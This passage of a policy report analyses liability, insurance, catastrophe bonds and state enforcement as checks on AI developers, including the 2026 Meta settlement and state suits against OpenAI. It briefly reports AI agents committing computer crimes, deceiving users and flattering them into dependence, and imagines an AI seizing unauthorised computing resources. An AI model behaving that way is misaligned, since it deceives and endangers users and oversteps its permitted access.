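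The narrow mandate would require insurers to take on risks that they now refuse. Insurers told Trout that some of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, compared with a typical 0.05 to 0.5 percent for ordinary cyber cover. He thinks the market would probably fail for limits much above $500 million, so he wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. If developers refused, the government could force insurance companies into a joint pool similar to American Nuclear Insurers, which would cost developers more than a mutual.

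At premium rates of 6 to 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic earns that much in about a day. If five developers each paid $160 million a year into a mutual, it would take two and a half years to collect enough for one full claim, so the mutual would need capital from its members at the start.

One advantage of a mutual is that developers could lend it engineers who understand the models, as nuclear operators have done for their industry. It would also keep the benefit of safety research that helped all its members, because no rival insurer could take those members away. Trout adds that under negligence, courts often judge reasonable care by industry practice, so an insurer that covered every developer might prefer to keep standards low. He therefore wants strict liability for the named catastrophes.

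The $2 billion limit is a weakness because it also limits the insurer's losses. Suppose an accident that would do $500 billion of harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $1 million in expected claims. Trout thinks that beyond some level of damages, a higher limit would not make anyone much more careful. That may be true of inspections, since a check that prevents a $2 billion accident may also prevent a much larger one. His argument is less convincing for expensive measures that help only in the worst accidents.

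Premiums would also have little effect on the race for market share, which Trout considers the larger problem. In the earlier example, an extra month of testing cost a developer $2 billion in lost business, ten times the highest premium above. The insurer's strongest tool would be its power to withdraw cover, which under a mandate would stop the developer from operating. This power would amount to a private licensing system, and in a mutual insurer the developer's competitors would help to run it. Insurers are exempt from much of American antitrust law, but not when they organise a boycott.

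### The government as insurer of last resort

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Building projects stalled because banks would not lend without insurance. In 2002 Congress agreed to share the losses from future attacks, and the government now pays 80 percent of insurers' losses above a deductible, up to a yearly limit of $100 billion.

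The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, so it does little to reward care. Price-Anderson's original government cover was only slightly better. Operators paid a fee, but it was based on a reactor's maximum power, so they could not lower it once they had built the plant.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a government scheme that would charge developers a fee each time they trained a large model. The fee would depend on the computing power used and on estimates of the danger by experts, including the developers themselves. To get honest answers, the government would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

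Suppose 40 percent of experts say that a model has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but on average they predicted that only 25 percent would. That answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about +0.47, and the opposite answer scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. If most people answer honestly, each person's best strategy is to do the same. A developer would still want to understate the danger to lower its fee, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when calculating its own fee and fining developers that collude.

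The method can elicit what experts believe, but it can't ensure that their estimates are accurate. For a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm, an estimated annual probability of 1 in 10,000 implies a fee of $1 billion a year, and an estimate of 1 in 1,000 implies $10 billion. Anthropic could easily pay the smaller fee, while the larger would take about 15 percent of its revenue. No event would show which estimate was correct in time to matter. Juries would have the same difficulty under Weil's proposal for punitive damages, though a single national survey would at least treat every developer alike.

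Trout would spend the fees on safety research that developers also fund themselves. Under his matching formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers each give $1 million, the project receives $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. The formula rewards research that several companies find useful, which each would otherwise leave the others to fund.

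For a disaster too large for any government to compensate, the fee would work more as a tax on risk than as insurance, and its value would come from preventing accidents.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets and pays them a high yearly return. If the named disaster happens, some or all of their money goes towards the insurer's losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI developers, which could be voluntary or a condition of a licence.

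The proposal estimates the price from past bonds. It assumes investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would demand four to six times that on top because the risk is so uncertain. A developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the sum covered each year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. That is under 0.5 percent of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and $10 million is little more than an hour of Anthropic's revenue. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

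The 2 percent figure is an assumption. If the true figure were 0.2 percent, developers would be paying 50 to 70 times the expected loss. If it were 12 percent, investors would roughly break even and earn nothing for taking the risk. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody would buy the bond at a plausible price, that would itself be a warning. It might be, but investors could also stay away because they did not understand the contract.

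Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so bonds covering AI disasters would lose money at the same time as the investors' technology shares. Some funds might buy these bonds and bet against technology shares, but others would demand a higher return.

A bond also needs a clear rule for when investors lose their money. A rule that waits for a court to find the developer liable would be accurate, but the ruling could take years. A rule based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of computing resources, would release the money quickly, but the payout might not match the harm. If the rule depended on losses across the industry, nobody would have to prove which model was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could pay out because of a rival's accident.

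To reward safety, AI Frontiers proposes tying each developer's yearly payment to an independent score of its safety practices. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already run tests that could contribute to the score. Without the score, a bond would have the same defect as full cover from an insurer that cannot check safety practices, because the developer would pay the same whether or not it took care.

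## Enforcement by regulators and state attorneys general

Mandatory insurance does little about harms that nobody sues over. Regulators, prosecutors and attorneys general can address some of these harms because they can bring a case without waiting for a victim to sue. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Each state's chief legal officer, the attorney general, enforces a similar state law.

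### Powers that private plaintiffs lack

A private plaintiff must have been injured, and usually sees the company's documents only after a judge finds her claim plausible. An attorney general can demand documents before suing. The FTC can order companies to answer questions about their business without suspecting them of wrongdoing, as it did with chatbot companies in September 2025.

Public enforcers can also seek a penalty for each violation without proving what each person lost. In the earlier example of voice-cloning fraud, all 150 victims would lose their lawsuits because none could show that the tools had caused her loss. A state suing for deception would only have to prove that the developer's statements about its safeguards were misleading.

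The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. Suppose a company makes one false safety claim and a million teenagers read it once a month for a year. If the claim is one violation, the maximum penalty is $2,500. If the court counts each teenager, the maximum is $2.5 billion, and if it counts each reading, $30 billion.

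Enforcers can also act against the product itself. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, until it added privacy notices and an age check. Private plaintiffs can ask courts for similar orders, but they usually settle for money.

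The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. Many state laws allow penalties for a first violation.

### When regulation works better than lawsuits

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making companies pay after an accident with telling them in advance what precautions to take.

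| Question | Which approach it favours | How it applies to large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risks and the cost of reducing them? | Liability, if the company knows more | Developers know far more than any agency |
| Could the company pay for the harm? | Regulation, if it could not | None could pay for a pandemic |
| Would victims sue? | Regulation, if many would not | Many losses are small or hard to trace to a model |
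| What does the system cost to run? | Usually liability, because legal costs arise only after harm occurs | The cost of supervision is modest, because there are few large developers |

Regulation helps when a company can't pay for the harm it might cause, as with the earlier company that has $4 billion in assets. Under strict liability, that company saves a net $10 million a year by skipping a $30 million precaution. Suppose a regulator requires the precaution and has a 25 percent chance each year of catching a company that skips it. Any fine above $40 million makes the company comply, and the company can afford that fine even though it couldn't pay for the $10 billion accident.

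But the regulator has to know that the precaution exists and what it costs. If the true cost were $60 million a year, the order would waste $10 million a year, because the precaution prevents only $50 million of expected harm. This is a serious problem for AI, because the best precautions may change with each new model.

Shavell concludes that regulation and liability work best together, with regulation setting a minimum and liability giving companies a reason to do more. He therefore opposes exempting a company from liability just because it followed the rules. The proposed Illinois shield for developers that publish safety documents would come close to such an exemption.

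### The states' case against Meta

The states' case against Meta shows these powers at work on a company that could pay almost any ordinary judgment. According to Rossini, the states began a joint investigation in 2021. In October 2023, 29 of them sued in federal court, as reported in CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026), and nine other attorneys general sued in their own states, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. They made three main claims:

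- **Deception:** Meta told the public that Facebook and Instagram were safe for young people while its own research linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and poor body image.
- **Unfair design:** It built features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications to make children use the apps compulsively.
- **Children's data:** It collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) forbids.

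Meta denied all the states' allegations. The states sued over Meta's own statements and design choices, which let them avoid much of the protection Section 230 gives platforms for what users post. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not bar that state's design claims against Meta. In June federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland refused to decide the main claims without a trial. She also ruled that Meta had not met COPPA's notice and consent requirements if the statute applied, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

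California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, on 18 August 2026. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) describes testimony from Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, that internal studies found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that prompted teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly even though very few teenagers used it.

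According to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), the four states wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties, or about a year of Meta's revenue. The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026) puts the most that the states might have sought at $1.4 trillion, or about seven years of revenue. A court would probably never have awarded that much, but even a 10 percent chance of owing $200 billion has an expected cost of $20 billion.

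### What Meta agreed to pay

Meta signed a settlement on 25 August, a week into the trial, and Gonzalez Rogers approved it the next day. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, so some reports, and Meta itself, give a total of about $18 billion.

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments in the signed documents.

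| Payment | Amount | When Meta pays |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion | Ten payments, the first by 26 September 2026 |
| Settlement of claims over Facebook data shared with outside companies | $0.46 billion | By 26 September 2026 |
| The states' costs | $0.08 billion | By 26 September 2026 |
| Contingent instalments | $5.02 billion | Only if Meta's rivals accept similar terms |

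The guaranteed payments total about $12.2 billion and the maximum is about $17.2 billion, slightly more than the $17.1 billion that New Jersey's attorney general announced. The maximum is 8.5 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, or about a month's revenue. But the payments are spread over a decade, and each guaranteed instalment equals only about two days of revenue. If Meta can earn 10 percent a year on its money, the guaranteed payments are equivalent to paying about $8.9 billion at once. The company told investors to expect a charge of about $10 billion.

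The News International reports that Meta's shares rose about 1 percent on the day of the announcement. Rossini writes that the share price "took a hit" but gives no figure. A small rise would mean that investors had expected something worse, because the settlement removed the risk of losing at trial. The lawsuit could still have been costly to Meta, since investors may have marked the shares down earlier.

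### What changes for teenagers

The settlement requires Meta to make many changes for users under 18. By default, Instagram and Facebook must hide like counts, mute notifications overnight and during school hours, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Meta must offer teenagers a feed in chronological order and answer 90 percent of their reports of harmful content within six hours. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) lists these terms along with limits on daily and night-time use, which become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent ones.

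| | Meta alone | If all three rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour per app, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long the limits last | Five years | Ten years |

Only a parent can loosen these limits. Time spent on messages or on videos of at least 22 minutes doesn't count towards them, so Meta now has a reason to steer teenagers towards longer videos. Meta must also get better at telling how old its users are. Within a year, an age check bought from another company must mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults.

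Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general had until late October to choose an independent auditor. The auditor, whom Meta pays, can see internal data and documents and question staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to fix it. The states get the full reports, and the public gets a summary. Most of the product changes are due between late December 2026 and August 2027, so it is too early to know whether they work.

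At the approval hearing, Gonzalez Rogers worried that teenagers would get around the controls and asked what would happen to those whose parents could not supervise them. The Daily Journal reports that she approved the deal anyway because she would not prolong such complicated litigation "for a tweak".

### Five billion dollars that depend on rivals

Meta must make the $5 billion of contingent payments only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all become subject to similar limits on teenagers, through settlements, new laws or independently audited voluntary changes. The richest of them must also owe the states comparable sums. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that these conditions would be met, since none of the three companies was a party to the case.

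Meta has been urging TikTok and YouTube to accept terms that would cost Meta another $5 billion. Meta may still benefit, because a teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram can open TikTok. If the limits apply to everyone, Meta loses fewer users to its competitors, which could be worth more than $500 million a year.

Trout argues that developers take too little care because delays would lose them customers to rivals. An ordinary judgment makes one company pay for its own conduct and leaves its rivals free to carry on, but an enforcer can try to bind the whole industry at once. For example, a state could settle with several AI developers and require each to complete the same safety tests before a release, provided the others accepted the same terms.

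The contingent money also gives the states a financial reason to pursue the other platforms. This makes further cases more likely, but it could also tempt a state to accept a deal like Meta's when a different one would protect children better. If a state gives a rival easier terms, it must also loosen Meta's.

### New Mexico went to trial

New Mexico had sued Meta separately, alleging that the company endangered children and broke state consumer law. The state refused to settle and has won far more money per resident. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations and imposed $375 million in penalties, $5,000 for each. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the harm and limited under-18s to 90 hours of use a month, about three hours a day.

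The two awards total $942 million, about $440 for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million people. California will get at most $2.2 billion from the multistate settlement, or about $56 per resident. At New Mexico's per-person rate, the whole country would have received about $150 billion. Meta is challenging both awards, so New Mexico may end up with much less, while California's first payment was due within a month of its settlement. New Mexico's daily limit is also looser than the one the other states negotiated.

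### The last time a regulator fined Facebook billions

In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had misled users about their privacy, and the company accepted an order forbidding it to do so again. After the press revealed in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking that order. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty at the time.

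The $5 billion equalled about a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue, much as the maximum in the 2026 settlement equals about a month of its 2025 revenue. Facebook's shares rose almost 2 percent the day news of the deal leaked in July 2019. The company also had to create a privacy committee on its board, submit to regular outside assessments, and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance every quarter. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not change Facebook's business of collecting data to sell advertising.

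In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to fully comply with the new order and of misleading parents about Messenger Kids, a chat app for children. It proposed banning Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and Meta went to court to stop it. Other claims over the Cambridge Analytica affair took years longer to resolve. In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay California $50 million in penalties over data it had shared with app developers, according to PPC Land's *California court signs $50M Meta privacy injunction over Facebook data controls* (2026). The August settlement covered similar claims by other states.

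Facebook's shareholders also sued its directors, alleging that they had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The suit was unusual because it targeted the people who made the decisions. The directors settled for $190 million in November 2025.

The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its order in 2019 and accused it again in 2023, which suggests that the 2019 penalty of a month's revenue did not make the company comply. This does not prove that the penalty had no effect, since nobody knows how Facebook would have behaved without it.

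### Fines in Europe, levied and collected

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Ireland supervises many of the largest American technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and in 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China.

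Collecting the money is much slower. According to Irish press reports in early 2026, the regulator had imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5 percent. An Irish court has to confirm a fine before the regulator can collect it, and an appeal delays confirmation for years. At the 10 percent return used earlier, a five-year delay saves a company about 38 percent of the fine. Meta and TikTok can afford to pay, so the state will probably collect whatever the courts uphold.

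Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined the face-search company Clearview AI €20 million, and the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. They appear to have collected little or nothing. Clearview has no European office and says European law does not apply to it. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible.

European Commission fines are easier to collect, because an appeal to the EU's courts does not automatically suspend them. Companies that appeal against the Commission's antitrust fines, for example, have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The Commission can fine large online platforms up to 6 percent of their worldwide revenue. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook had been designed to be addictive and had failed to keep out children under 13. Six percent of Meta's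 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion, roughly the same as the states' guaranteed payments but due all at once.

### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The eight October suits adapt the case against Meta, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. The states mainly claim that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse the company of designing the chatbot to flatter users and imitate emotion to make people depend on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

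The complaints list several harms that private plaintiffs would struggle to sue over, such as small losses from poor tax advice. They also cite AI agents that committed computer crimes or deceived their users, using OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. A state can bring such a claim without finding a customer whom the tests injured, though it still has to show that OpenAI broke the law.

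Potential penalties vary by state. Arizona allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer fraud law. If a court there counted 75,000 violations, as the New Mexico jury did, the maximum would be $750 million, or about a week of OpenAI's revenue. Iowa allows $40,000 per violation but does not count the same conduct towards several people as separate violations, so the total could be tiny.

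The nine cases will proceed in nine state courts, so OpenAI could win some and lose others, and each state can seek its own changes to ChatGPT. If the companies' experience is any guide, pressure to agree on one set of terms will grow as the trials approach. Meta negotiated with the states for more than two years before it settled.

### Penalties in the new AI laws

Consumer protection laws mostly let states punish developers for misleading the public. Newer AI laws also require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or assess their models' risks.

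| Law | Maximum fine | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes. Duties began in August 2025, and fines in August 2026 |
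| EU AI Act, banned uses such as manipulative systems that cause serious harm | 7 percent of worldwide revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher | Yes. The bans began in February 2025, and fines in August 2025 |

Developers that released a general-purpose model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the EU AI Act. The Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

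The American fines are tiny compared with large developers' revenue. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. New York's legislature originally passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before the law took effect. Deterring the $4 billion company in the earlier example would take an expected fine of more than $10 million a year. With a 25 percent chance of being caught and a $1 million fine per violation, the company would face that much only if it committed more than 40 violations a year.

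The EU's fines are much larger. A fine of 3 percent of Anthropic's current revenue would be about $2 billion. With the same 25 percent chance of being caught, the expected cost would be $500 million. That would justify the $300 million safety fix in the example of Weil's proposal, but not an extra month of testing that cost a developer $2 billion in lost business.

Another weakness of SB 53 is that developers decide much of what they promise in the safety frameworks it requires them to publish and follow. A company that promises less has fewer ways to break the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, so the group could do no more than ask the state to investigate.

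An investigation that ends in a small penalty can still deter a developer if it embarrasses the company or uncovers evidence for other lawsuits. If a developer publishes a false statement about its safety testing, the state can also sue for deception, with separate penalties for each violation. SB 53 may therefore deter developers more by putting their promises on record than through its fines.

### Whether companies just pay and carry on

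Critics often say that large companies treat fines as a running cost. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, called the sum of the Meta settlement "a rounding error for Meta" (Hendrix 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). Her group brings many of the private suits against OpenAI, so it has an interest in arguing that settlements with the states are not enough.

Comparing the penalty with what Meta gained by breaking the law is a better test of deterrence than measuring it as a share of revenue. *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual ad revenue from U.S. youth* (Raffoul et al., 2023) estimated that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. On that estimate, the guaranteed settlement equals about two and a half years of Instagram's revenue from minors, and a larger share of its profits. Instagram would have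 earned some of that revenue even if the app had been safer, so the settlement may well exceed Meta's gain from a few years of unlawful conduct, but it probably does not exceed the gain from a decade.

Fixed payments also do little to change what Meta does next. Under the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with 46 states, worth at least $206 billion over 25 years, payments rise and fall with cigarette sales. The largest companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, which gave people a reason to smoke less. Meta owes the same guaranteed sum no matter how much teenagers use Instagram, so any further deterrence has to come from the product changes and the threat of new lawsuits.

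Critics disagree about how much the product changes will achieve. Alissa Cooper, a technology policy researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out in Hendrix's discussion that the algorithm that chooses what teenagers see stays on by default. Few people change default settings, as the low take-up of "Take a Break" suggests. The time limits are also on by default, however, and teenagers cannot lift them without a parent. Rossini considers this shift the most important part of the deal.

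The auditor might not be able to tell whether teenagers are better off. Cooper and the law professor Matthew Lawrence both worry that it will check whether Meta installed the promised features but won't measure sleep, distress or compulsive use. Cooper notes that the settlement does not rule out such measurements, so whether the auditor makes them depends largely on the plan that it, the states and Meta agree on.

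### Rules written in a settlement

Critics also object that the settlement sets national policy without a vote. Calvert, a technology policy scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, reports complaints that some of its terms would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them, and that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". Lawrence compares the settlement to a Trojan horse because it lets the industry shape its own rules. A new app that becomes popular with teenagers could also have to accept similar limits before the stricter terms apply, which might burden start-ups that played no part in the original harm.

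Rossini replies that Congress could have written rules years ago and did not. Meta also agreed to the terms, which makes a constitutional objection weaker than it would be against a statute. The judge had to approve the terms as well. Courts have become less sympathetic to the platforms' free-speech arguments. In August 2026 a federal judge held that the algorithmic feeds shown to children were not protected speech, although higher courts may disagree.

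These replies do not address the people the settlement affects who were not consulted. Adults may have to prove their age to keep using Instagram, which could put their privacy at risk. A legislature would at least have had to hear from them. AI developers may instead be left out of the settlement, because it does not count chatbot apps as new competitors. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, nonetheless told Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that she sees it as a warning to AI companies that they will not get five to seven years to work out how to protect children.

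### Politics, budgets and hired lawyers

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general go on to run for governor or the Senate. The eight October suits against OpenAI came less than three weeks before the midterm elections. An attorney general may therefore sue an unpopular company rather than a more harmful one that few voters have heard of, or claim victory with a large headline figure. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, has reached three settlements of more than $1 billion with technology companies, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

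Republican and Democratic attorneys general ran the multistate case against Meta together, which is good evidence against the charge of partisanship. Having many enforcers also makes it harder for one election to end enforcement, because states can keep suing when federal agencies lose interest. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, an AI writing tool, and in August 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to end a 2019 children's privacy decree against TikTok after the company paid $400 million. However, the federal government may try to stop the states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

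Lack of funding is harder to fix. The FTC, which also polices mergers and fraud across the economy, had a 2025 budget of about $425 million, roughly what Meta takes in every 19 hours. Lawrence would prefer that an agency with a hundred specialists supervise Meta's auditor, instead of a rotating committee of attorneys general's offices that have other work. In the contest model described earlier, a public enforcer can have as much at stake as the company, but it can't spend accordingly if the legislature won't fund it. Making the company pay the auditor helps, as long as the states can tell whether the auditor is doing its job.

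Many states therefore hire private law firms for a share of the winnings. The practice became famous in the tobacco cases, where arbitrators awarded $8.2 billion to the private lawyers who had represented Florida, Texas and Mississippi. Critics say these lawyers have a reason to favour cash over product changes, which earn them nothing, and that firms may win the work by donating to an attorney general's campaign. A state can protect itself by paying for hours worked or capping the fee, and by keeping its own lawyers in charge of settlement talks. In 2010 the California Supreme Court allowed local governments to hire lawyers on contingency for some public cases if government lawyers kept control of the litigation.

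Without private law firms, a small state could rarely afford a case like the one against Meta. Nebraska has about two million people, and OpenAI takes in more in two months than the state government collects in general taxes in a year. If Nebraska had to rely on its own staff, OpenAI could reasonably expect the state to settle for very little.
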